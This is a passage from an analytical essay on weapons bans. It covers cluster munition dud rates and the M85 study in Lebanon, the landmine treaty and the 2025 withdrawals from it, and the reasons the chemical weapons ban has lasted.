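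The number of duds depends on the number of bomblets as well as the failure rate. A full load from one American multiple-rocket launcher, 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each, would leave about 77 duds at a failure rate of 1%. Norwegian People's Aid, in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), compared two versions of the same US missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. If 10% of the warheads and submunitions failed, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, and 500 missiles with submunitions would leave 47,500. The organisation clears mines and bomblets and campaigns against both, but its arithmetic is hard to dispute.

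The United States tried to solve the problem by lowering the failure rate. In December 2007 Congress banned exports of cluster munitions that failed more than 1% of the time, at first for one year. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a policy that US forces would stop using munitions that left more than 1% of their explosives unexploded after 2018. According to the Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a campaigners' record of national policies, the government reversed the Pentagon policy in November 2017, about a year before the deadline.

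The government abandoned the standard and kept the weapons that failed it, rather than waiting for engineers to meet it. The deadline was based on an assumed rate of progress, and when the deadline for such a standard arrives, a government that still wants the weapon can change the threshold.

The policy still coincided with a long period of restraint. According to the Monitor, US forces last used cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009, and the United States last budgeted for new ones in 2007. The 1% rule did not apply until after 2018, so it cannot fully explain this restraint.

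### The M85 in Lebanon

The best candidate for a weapon that met the 1% standard was the M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet weighing about 300 grams. The spin of the shell arms its fuze, and the bomblet should explode when it hits the ground. If it doesn't, a slow-burning charge should set off the detonator 15 seconds after arming. Britain used the M85 in Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74% would fail. Norwegian People's Aid says that Norway and many other countries were persuaded to buy bomblets of this type by producers' test results, which showed failure rates as low as 1%.

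Israel fired shells filled with M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, went there to find out how many of the bomblets had failed to explode. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study. Israel had not released its firing records, so they estimated how many bomblets had fallen on a site by counting the casings and base sections left by the shells, each of which had held 49 bomblets. They then compared that estimate with the number of duds.

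Researchers confirmed 19 M85 sites, examined six in detail and had a trained team search four of those six on and below the surface. They obtained firm figures from three sites.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

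The researchers left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because the bomblets did not cause those failures. This removed 43 duds from the count at Bafliyah. If those duds are included, a quarter of the bomblets fired at the site failed.

The sample is only eight shells, and its dud rate is biased upwards because clearance teams reported a site only if they found duds there. With a true dud rate of 1%, about 61% of M85 shells would leave no duds, so many successful strikes would have gone unreported. This bias could inflate the average, but it could not explain the site east of Aytarun. At a 1% dud rate, four shells should leave about two duds, and the chance of 19 or more is less than one in a trillion if bomblets fail independently.

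A shared defect is harder to rule out, since every M85 the researchers saw in Lebanon dated from 1990. Other estimates of the failure rate were lower. The head of UN clearance work in the area told the news agency IPS that the average was at least 6%, and another clearance group estimated 1.5 to 3% at one site before anyone had searched it fully. King and colleagues did not claim to measure the average for the whole war. They have strong evidence that the M85 often failed far more than 1% of the time, but weaker evidence that 10% was typical.

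### Why the tests missed it

Norway had tested the M85 thoroughly. In 2006 its forces fired 9,408 of the bomblets at a range in Hjerkinn, and 104 became duds, a rate of 1.11%. Even with that many trials, the statistical uncertainty ranged from about 0.9% to 1.3%, so the test could not establish whether the weapon met a 1% standard at Hjerkinn. The results also did not indicate the higher dud rates found in Lebanon.

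The test also showed that the self-destruct device contributed little. It could work only in bomblets that had armed properly, and 95 of the 104 duds had not armed properly. It set off 26 bomblets that would otherwise have been duds and failed in the other nine duds. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38%. The range was flat, hard gravel, on which the main fuze works well, so the trial tested the device in only 35 bomblets.

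The soil at the three sites in Lebanon was mostly stony and hard, so soft ground does not explain the dud rate there. The guns may explain part of the gap, though it is unclear how much. Stronger propellant charges spin the shell faster, which damages more bomblets as they leave it. In Norway the dud rate rose to 1.47% at the strongest charge the guns could fire, and Israel's longer-barrelled guns could fire a stronger one.

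A limit defined by an error rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error, and officials and manufacturers had some freedom in choosing which number to quote. In 2006 the British defence ministry combined a 2.3% result from a trial in Norway with a 0.74% result from factory acceptance tests and reported 1.9%. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% by leaving out duds that had not armed. To check whether those were harmless, testers tumbled unarmed duds in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling. Norwegian People's Aid reports in *Dangerous dud rate* that 19.4% of the M85s tumbled this way exploded.

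A low advertised dud rate can also change how soldiers use a weapon. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. The same could happen with targeting software if good test scores lead commanders to use it in more crowded places.

### What the 2008 convention exempts

The M85 study came out in December 2007, during the Oslo process, in which more than 90 states were negotiating a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Some governments wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device, and others wanted to exempt those that failed less than 1% of the time. Both groups treated the M85 as the model of an acceptable weapon.

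King and colleagues objected to the exemption on several grounds. The M85 was the best bomblet of its kind, so if it failed, lesser ones would do worse. Inspectors could not verify a dud rate, because tests did not predict performance in combat and most states kept their data secret. Even a true dud rate of 1% would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon, where Israel had fired an estimated four million bomblets of all types. This last objection holds even if the makers' figure was correct.

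Negotiators finished the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008 without adopting either exemption. Norwegian People's Aid, in *NPA side event at the 13th Meeting of States Parties*, says the study played a key role in the campaign. But the group has an interest in saying so, and Austria and Norway had suspended use of their own M85s before the study appeared. The study's clearest effect was on the debate, because after Lebanon the defenders of an exemption could no longer point to a weapon that had met the standard in war.

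The treaty's first article forbids parties to use, make, keep or transfer cluster munitions "never under any circumstances". But Article 2(2)(c) says that a weapon does not count as a cluster munition if it has all of these features, which must serve to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from duds:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition
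- a design that lets each submunition detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each one
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each one

The exemption does not specify a dud rate. Most of its conditions describe the weapon's construction, which an inspector can check without firing it. The cap on the number of submunitions also limits the damage if the reliability claims prove wrong. At a dud rate of 10%, a munition with nine submunitions leaves fewer than one dud on average, while a rocket with 644 leaves about 64.

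This makes the treaty more durable than a 1% rule would have been. Even a 300-gram bomblet that never failed would be banned for parties to the treaty, because it would be too light. But nobody showed that the exempted weapons were reliable in combat. King and colleagues did not study them, and noted that live-testing enough of these advanced munitions to get statistically useful results would cost too much. The rule also requires the submunition to find its own target, so negotiators trying to protect civilians in 2008 treated a form of machine targeting as a safeguard.

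### Withdrawal and new purchases

The convention has held among its members. Human Rights Watch, in *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), counts 112 parties and reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. But most states that expected to need the weapons did not join. Russia and Ukraine have used them in their war, and Iran, Thailand and Myanmar used them in the year to mid-2026. According to DanChurchAid's *New report* (2026), cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine.

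Some of the cluster munitions in Ukraine came from the United States, which began supplying them in 2023. They included shells with M42 and M46 bomblets, an older type without self-destruct devices. Norwegian People's Aid, which still clears these bomblets from past wars, estimated in its *reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* that at least 20% would fail. If so, their dud rate was at least twenty times the 1% that the US government had once aimed for. Ukraine wanted the weapons, and the duds would mainly endanger Ukrainians.

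Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the convention, and in March 2025 it became the first state to do so. Its notification cited "significant advancements" in the technology since 2008, including better self-destruct mechanisms that "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid responded by republishing the M85 study, and maintained that no cluster munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. Lithuania borders Russia's Kaliningrad region and Belarus, and its security probably mattered more to the decision than any new fuze, but the claim of better technology gave it a humanitarian reason for leaving. The treaty's rules did not depend on dud rates, but concern about duds was one reason for the ban, so a government could argue that the case for it had weakened. Governments can make the same argument against any total ban defended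 mainly by pointing to defects, including the ban on landmines, some of which also self-destruct.

The United States is buying cluster munitions again. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) cites media reports that the Pentagon signed a deal worth at least $210 million for a new cluster shell, the XM1208, from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. In 2026 the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send more cluster munitions to Ukraine.

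American officials do not always argue about dud rates, however. After Iran fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israeli cities in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned them as an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". As Human Rights Watch pointed out in *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), this is close to the convention's position and contrary to US policy. An objection to the whole type would apply equally to the XM1208, whatever its dud rate turns out to be.

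## Why did the landmine treaty ban even self-destructing mines, and why are states leaving it?

Governments had already chosen between an error rate and a total ban for landmines a decade before the cluster munitions treaty. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near it. In 1996 members of the CCW agreed to allow such mines if nearly all stopped working within four months, or if soldiers kept civilians away from them. A year later a different group of states banned every anti-personnel mine, including those that met the 1996 rules.

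### The 1996 standard

Artillery, rockets and aircraft can scatter mines over land an army does not hold. The army cannot fence a minefield behind enemy lines, so negotiators limited how long these "remotely delivered" mines could stay dangerous. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, requires every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine to have two devices. One destroys the mine automatically, and the other is a back-up that disables the mine when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs down. At most 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

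If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, 1,000 will be left after a month and ten will still work after four months. The back-up has to disable the other 990, unless some of them explode late.

The standard makes a large difference. Suppose an ordinary mine stays live for 20 years, or 7,300 days. In roughly the worst case that the protocol allows, 90% of the mines are live for 30 days, 9.9% for 120 days and 0.1% for the full 20 years. The average is then

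0.9 × 30 + 0.099 × 120 + 0.001 × 7,300 ≈ 46 days

An army would have to lay about 158 times as many self-destructing mines as ordinary ones to create the same total danger over time. But all of them may be live during the first month, when a child who steps on one is no safer than in any other minefield. The standard limits how long the mines are dangerous, but they still can't distinguish a child from a soldier.

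The protocol is looser for mines that soldiers lay by hand. These need no self-destruct device if the army marks and fences the area, monitors it, and clears it before leaving. These duties don't apply if the army loses the area to an enemy attack. States could also postpone the self-destruct rules for older mines by up to nine years, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that Belarus invoked this clause in 2004.

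The protocol has no inspectors to check whether mines meet its reliability limits, and it prescribes no test, although its members consult each other and report once a year. Proving that a type of mine meets a 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted the compromise in Amended Protocol II, and none has joined the total ban.

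### How campaigners built the stigma

The CCW works by consensus, so the states that relied most on mines could block anything stricter. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups, wanted a ban with no exceptions.

The political scientist Richard Price analysed the campaign's methods in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Campaigners first turned a routine weapon into a public issue by publicising what it did to civilians. They built a network across many countries that included sympathetic officials. They also attached the new norm against mines to norms that people already accepted, which Price calls "grafting". These were the duty to spare civilians and the revulsion at chemical weapons. Finally, they pressed governments to justify their mines in public.

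After that last step, armies had to show that they needed mines. Previously, they had long treated mines as ordinary equipment, and critics had to show what was wrong with them. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts concluded that the military value of anti-personnel mines was limited and did not justify their human cost. Generals who disagreed then had to answer evidence from past wars as well as photographs of amputees.

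Self-destructing mines complicated this campaign, because most of the photographs showed victims of mines that had lain in the ground for years, and a mine that blows itself up after a month would have caused far fewer of those injuries. There were still several reasons to refuse an exemption. A self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is live, and some timers fail. A villager who sees a mine can't tell whether it has a timer, or whether the timer worked. An exemption would also have favoured rich armies, which could afford the newer mines, and left poorer armies with little reason to give up their cheap ones.

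Better engineering would address only the worry about failed timers. Even with a perfect timer, the argument about fairness would still apply, and so would the basic objection that a mine does not distinguish between people. Opponents of autonomous weapons later adopted that objection, which Rosert and Sauer think was a mistake.

### Why the American exceptions failed

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. In *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, Rutherford (1999) compares the process with the 1899 Hague conference because at both, states negotiated by majority vote and without the support of many major powers.

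The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for several changes. It wanted to keep mines in South Korea, where they help defend the border with the North, and to have up to nine years to comply. It wanted the right to withdraw if it was attacked. It also wanted to keep its "mixed" systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines that stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. All the mines in these systems self-destruct.

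The United States proposed to classify the anti-personnel mines in its mixed systems as anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when somebody tampers with it. The draft treaty already allowed anti-tank mines with built-in anti-handling devices, which some American allies used, and American officials thought it unfair to allow those but ban the American mines. Their complaint had some merit, because both protect anti-tank mines from people. But the American anti-personnel mines lay separately on the ground, where a passer-by could set them off.

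Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have blocked the text until it got its way, but it had no such power in Oslo, where the other delegations feared that one exception would lead to more. President Bill Clinton declined to sign, although Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes him as an early champion of a ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa.

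### A total ban on an indiscriminate weapon

The treaty's members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and the treaty allows no reservations. The older definition, in Amended Protocol II, covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which leaves room for argument about a mine with two purposes. The 1997 treaty closed that gap by omitting the word "primarily".

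The ban is therefore total, but the reason for it is harder to classify. The preamble mentions the civilians whom mines kill and maim, and the duty to distinguish between civilians and combatants. Using mines breaches that duty because their triggers respond to pressure or movement and cannot detect who is there. This is a technical defect that a better sensor might one day correct.

Such a sensor would not make the mine lawful, however, because the treaty defines the banned weapon as one that its victim sets off. Even if a mine had a camera and software that recognised enemy soldiers without error, it would still explode because a person came near it, so the ban would cover it. The ban would not apply if a soldier watched the same camera and decided when to set off the charge by remote control.

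Since landmines count as autonomous weapons, most of the world's states have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon that targets people, however accurate it is. The treaty would still ban a mine that could tell civilians from fighters, but the ban would lose part of its public justification, because campaigners could no longer say that the weapon treats a farmer like a fighter.

### Members, stockpiles and casualties

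The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999 and had 166 members by December 2025. The five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession have since brought the total to 162. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed all their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in total, and 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

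The casualty record is mixed. The ICBL's annual *Landmine Monitor* counts everyone known to have been killed or injured by mines and other explosives left over from war. The figures below are those it first reported for each year.

| Year | Killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

These totals are a poor measure of whether the treaty works, because they include casualties from improvised mines made by armed groups and from unexploded shells and bomblets. According to *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025), by the mine-clearing charity MAG, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties in 2024, about a quarter of the total. That number was still three times the 2020 figure and the highest since 2011.

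Half of the landmine casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the global rise in casualties to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That explanation fits Myanmar better than Syria, where casualties rose by more than half because people were returning home to land that was already mined. The ban has done most where governments accepted it, but it cannot protect people from mines laid before then.

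### American policy since 1997

The United States, which has not joined the treaty, has changed its landmine policy under almost every president, often over whether to allow self-destructing mines. In 2004 George W. Bush decided to give up long-lived mines after 2010 but keep those with timers. In 2014 Barack Obama ruled out all anti-personnel mines except on the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted that restriction in 2020 for mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In late 2024 Biden made an exception and sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

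On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. Abramson reports that Hegseth's memo removes the geographic limits and lets combatant commanders decide when and where to deploy "non-persistent" mines. American policy is again based on the technical argument that failed in Oslo.

For most of this period, American practice changed less than American policy. Between the treaty and the transfers to Ukraine, the United States sent no banned mines abroad, produced no new ones, and used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Amended Protocol II permitted much more than that, so the stigma may have restrained a country that never accepted the ban. But American forces were mostly fighting insurgents in those years and had little need for minefields, so it is impossible to tell from this record whether stigma or lack of need explains the restraint.

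### Why five states left

Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The five governments cited the threat from Russia. In a joint statement in March 2025, ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their forces free to choose their means of defence, possibly including new weapons systems, but they did not claim that modern mines were safer for civilians. Finland cited its defence needs in the "deteriorated security environment", according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing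 the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

The governments leaving the treaty cited a greater threat and hardly mentioned better mines. By contrast, Lithuania had cited improved self-destruct mechanisms when it left the cluster munitions treaty a few months earlier. The governments judged that the danger of invasion outweighed the objection that mines harm civilians indiscriminately, which technology had not refuted. They could have reached the same judgement if mines had not changed at all since 1997.

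Cuba, which never joined the treaty, has long reasoned the same way. In statements collected by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), Cuba acknowledges the humanitarian concerns but says it cannot renounce mines because it needs them to preserve its sovereignty and territory.

Fear of Russia does not fully explain the decisions either, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. But Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, while the Baltic states are small enough for an invader to cross quickly.

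Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines, and Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said that Poland aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours if a threat arose. All five states that left the treaty still belong to Amended Protocol II, the weaker 1996 agreement, which now sets their legal minimum. Their forces must either fence and monitor any hand-laid minefield or use mines that meet the self-destruct standard.

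This favours conditional rules, because a state under pressure can stay within a rule that still lets it use the weapon. But such a rule may do little to protect civilians. Russia also belongs to Amended Protocol II, and Ukraine's foreign ministry accuses it of using anti-personnel mines "extensively" since 2014. The protocol permits a great deal of mine-laying, so extensive use would not by itself prove a breach.

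### Ukraine and the rule against leaving during a war

Ukraine could not leave as the others did, because it was at war. Article 20 of the treaty lets any member withdraw on six months' notice, with a full explanation of its reasons. But if the member is in an armed conflict when the six months expire, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold during war, when armies would most want to break it.

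In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Its foreign ministry argued that the mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", because only one side had given up the weapon. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) mentions military analysts who thought mines could help slow the Russian advance.

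The treaty has no provision for suspension. Its members, meeting in Geneva in December 2025 without Ukraine, affirmed that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation". One of the *Landmine Monitor*'s editors, in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), called Ukraine's move a "fantasy suspension". The members have the better legal case, since a right to suspend the treaty in wartime would make the restriction in Article 20 meaningless.

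Winning the legal argument has not made Ukraine comply with the treaty, which still binds it. Ukraine accepted American mines, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) notes increasing signs that the country used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear.

Article 20 may also have encouraged the other withdrawals. Because it keeps members in the treaty during a war, a state that expects to be invaded and thinks it will need mines has to leave while it is still at peace. Without the clause, Finland and Poland might have stayed in for as long as peace lasted, but the treaty would then have offered little protection in the wars it was written for.

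### How the treaty's defenders reply

The ICRC has answered that these weapons "belong in the past and must stay in the past". It credits the treaty with a dramatic fall in casualties and warns that any retreat could reverse decades of progress. The ICBL responded in *Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor* (2025) that "turning back is not an option". In *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Human Rights Watch urged governments to condemn the withdrawals openly.

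Governments were more cautious. At the Geneva meeting, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the departing states. The final report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this language was too weak. Many of the treaty's members are allies of the states that left, which may explain the mild wording.

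The treaty's defenders make two arguments. The first is that mines harm civilians indiscriminately, no matter who lays them or why. A Polish mine can kill a Polish child, even long after the danger of invasion has passed. A greater threat of invasion does not refute this argument, although a government may decide that it would rather accept those deaths than risk occupation.

The other argument is that mines have little military value, so the states leaving the treaty are giving up their principles for almost nothing. Some delegations in Geneva argued that the human harm outweighed any claimed military usefulness. The belief that mines have little military value made the ban easier to accept in the 1990s, and the ICRC's study of 26 conflicts supported it. But this is an empirical claim about warfare, so it can go out of date, as a claim about error rates can. The war in Ukraine has weakened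 it. Minefields helped Russia stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2023, and although much of their effect came from anti-tank mines, anti-personnel mines made those harder to clear.

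## Why has the ban on chemical weapons lasted?

No country has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that forbids making, keeping or using toxic chemicals as weapons. Its 193 members include the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The ban dates to 1899, and since then armies have used gas on a large scale in the First World War, Ethiopia, China, Iran and Syria. The ban survived each time, and many people still think gas is worse than the bombs and shells that kill far more people. Scholars disagree about whether this revulsion has kept armies from using gas.

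### Shells but not cylinders

The conference that banned bombing from balloons for five years also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. The gas ban had no end date. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that nobody had yet developed such a shell, and that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody could yet know whether gas would be crueller than existing weapons.

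On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders on the ground near Ypres in Belgium. The declaration banning gas shells did not mention cylinders. Germany argued that chlorine was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Soon both sides were firing gas shells too, which the declaration clearly covered. When the Red Cross appealed in 1918 for an agreement to give up gas, Germany replied that this was impossible, the Church Times reported at the time.

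After the war, chemical companies and military gas departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. Price and Tannenwald argue that these exaggerations backfired by frightening people into demanding a new ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning it only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on first use instead. Delegates accepted it partly because they thought it merely repeated existing law.

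The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol banned the use of poisonous gases and similar liquids and materials in war, regardless of how they were delivered. It did not ban making or storing them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to use gas against non-members and against any enemy that used it first, so between most members the protocol in effect banned only first use.

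### Haldane's case for gas

The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had fought in the trenches and tested early respirators by breathing chlorine. In *Callinicus* (1925), published in the year of the Geneva Protocol, he argued that gas was more humane than the weapons governments still allowed. Mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, had caused 150,000 British casualties, of whom fewer than 4,000, or about one in 40, died. Shells killed about one in three of the people they hit. Only one mustard gas casualty in 200 became permanently unfit.

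Tear gas seemed even more humane. In the Argonne in 1915, German troops used it to capture about 2,400 French soldiers, who were temporarily blinded but almost all unwounded. Haldane suggested that war would be humane if nobody were allowed to wear goggles and shells could contain only tear gas and a small bursting charge. He didn't expect governments to adopt these rules, but he called the ban on such gases "sentimentalism" and wanted Britain to renounce the Washington agreement. Arkin makes the same kind of argument when he claims that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers.

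Haldane's figure of one death in 40 mustard gas casualties describes a trained army with good equipment, and villagers without masks could expect a much higher death rate. Most of the soldiers exposed to mustard gas had respirators. In March 1918 the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area the size of central London and caused 4,500 casualties. Fifty died, and Haldane wrote that all of them had died because they took off their respirators too soon. The early chlorine clouds, by contrast, caught troops with little or no protection and killed at least a quarter of the casualties. Haldane also dismissed the prediction that mustard gas would cause cancer, but later research on workers who made it found that it does.

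However, better figures would not have changed the rule, because the Geneva Protocol bans poisonous gas without mentioning how many people it kills. A government that wanted to keep its cluster munitions could offer to meet a 1% dud rate, but the gas ban had no such threshold, so Haldane could only ask his country to leave the treaty.

Supporters of the ban also worried about deadlier gases, which the death rate from earlier ones could not rule out. History News Network quotes a 1925 letter to the Senate in which General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, argued that allowing any gas would "open the way for the use of the most deadly gasses" and the poisoning of whole populations. Haldane expected future chemical weapons to resemble past ones, because chemists already knew most of the simple molecules that form vapours. But in 1936 a German chemist discovered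 tabun, the first nerve agent, which can kill in tiny amounts through the skin as well as the lungs.

According to Price and Tannenwald, Senator David Reed made an argument like Haldane's in the US Senate, complaining that the protocol would force Americans to shoot and bayonet "the next savage race" they fought instead of "blinding them for an hour or so". The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, but the argument that gas was more humane gradually disappeared from public debate. Neither Italy, which gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, nor Iraq, which used gas in the 1980s, defended its attacks that way.

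Haldane also thought people objected to gas because it was new and incomprehensible, and he predicted that familiarity and scientific education would weaken the objection. Instead it grew stronger. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, an American history programme that interviewed Price, attributes this to people becoming used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that they never should.

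In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) use a survey experiment to test something close to Haldane's comparison. They asked 1,046 American adults about imaginary military strikes, randomly varying the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the weapon. Civilian deaths mattered most, but when deaths and effectiveness were equal, respondents preferred conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical weapons. They often chose an operation with a favoured weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer people. Some may have been thinking of the victims' suffering, which the death toll leaves out, so they weren't necessarily reacting only to the weapon's name.

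Some of the public's disapproval is also insincere. Blair and his co-authors used lists that let people reveal support for chemical weapons without admitting it directly, and found that 10% to 17% of Americans hide their real view when asked openly. Private opposition is therefore weaker than it appears in ordinary polls, but people would have little reason to hide their support if it carried no shame.

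### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, and Japan used gas against Chinese troops. But in the European fighting neither side deliberately began a gas war, although both had expected one and stockpiled gas for it. Germany even had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked.

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation. Britain and Germany had exchanged promises not to use gas first, and each knew the other could respond in kind. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro doubts that this fear is enough to explain the restraint. Between the wars, governments had condemned gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians as inhumane. All three invited retaliation in kind, but only the restraint on gas lasted.

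Legro argues that armed forces give up most easily what doesn't suit their way of fighting. The German navy treated attacks on trade as a central task, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around heavy bombing. No service had a similar commitment to gas. British officers remembered it as a technical nuisance run by civilian chemists. German commanders wanted fast armoured advances, and gas would slow them by clogging supply lines with munitions and contaminating the ground ahead. Haldane describes how the Germans shelled Armentières so heavily with mustard gas in 1918 that their own troops had orders to stay out for a fortnight.

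The rules on bombing and gas also differed in form. The bombing rules allowed attacks on military targets but not civilian ones, and crews who missed at night could break them by accident, as the Germans did over London in 1940. A ban on all gas is easier to obey, and violations are easier to see. If the Washington conference had followed its experts and banned gas only against cities, the gas rule would have depended on the same unclear distinction between military and civilian targets.

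Accidents with gas did happen, and Legro shows that commanders played them down:

- Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge in Jaslo in 1939, killing several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In summer 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors conceded only that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single bomb.
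- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid and the gas killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to keep the cause secret.

Legro reads these cases as evidence of military culture, but an army that feared retaliation would have behaved much the same. He himself reports that Halder feared starting a gas war. British decisions in 1944 are better evidence for Legro's view. British planners thought gas might help them break through if the offensive in Italy or France stalled. The chiefs of staff, led by the air force, did not want to give up explosives and incendiaries to make room for gas, even though the bombing campaign was not working as intended.

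Price and Tannenwald reply that Legro's explanation depends on the taboo. Armies were unprepared for gas partly because law and public disgust had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation also needs explaining, because governments did not dread firebombing in the same way, though it could be just as destructive. These are good points, but they make the taboo hard to test, since any evidence of unpreparedness or fear can then also count as evidence for the taboo.

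### What would tell the explanations apart?

If fear of retaliation explains restraint, we would expect armies to use gas on enemies who can't retaliate with it. If the explanation is that gas has little value against modern forces, we would expect armies to use it on troops without masks and protective clothing. If a taboo explains restraint, we would expect armies to hold back even when gas would work and the enemy can't retaliate, and those that do use it to try to hide what they did.

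| Attacker and target | Could the target reply in kind? | Did its troops have good protection? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | No | Yes |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | To some extent | To some extent | No |
| Iraq and Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Mostly not | Yes |
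| Iraq and the US-led coalition, 1991 | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of these cases don't show whether fear of retaliation or low military value explains restraint, because the targets that couldn't retaliate also lacked good protection. They do show that the taboo alone did not protect those targets. In the clearest example, Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians for years but did not use gas in 1991 against an enemy with protective suits and nuclear weapons, though its government's moral views had presumably not changed.

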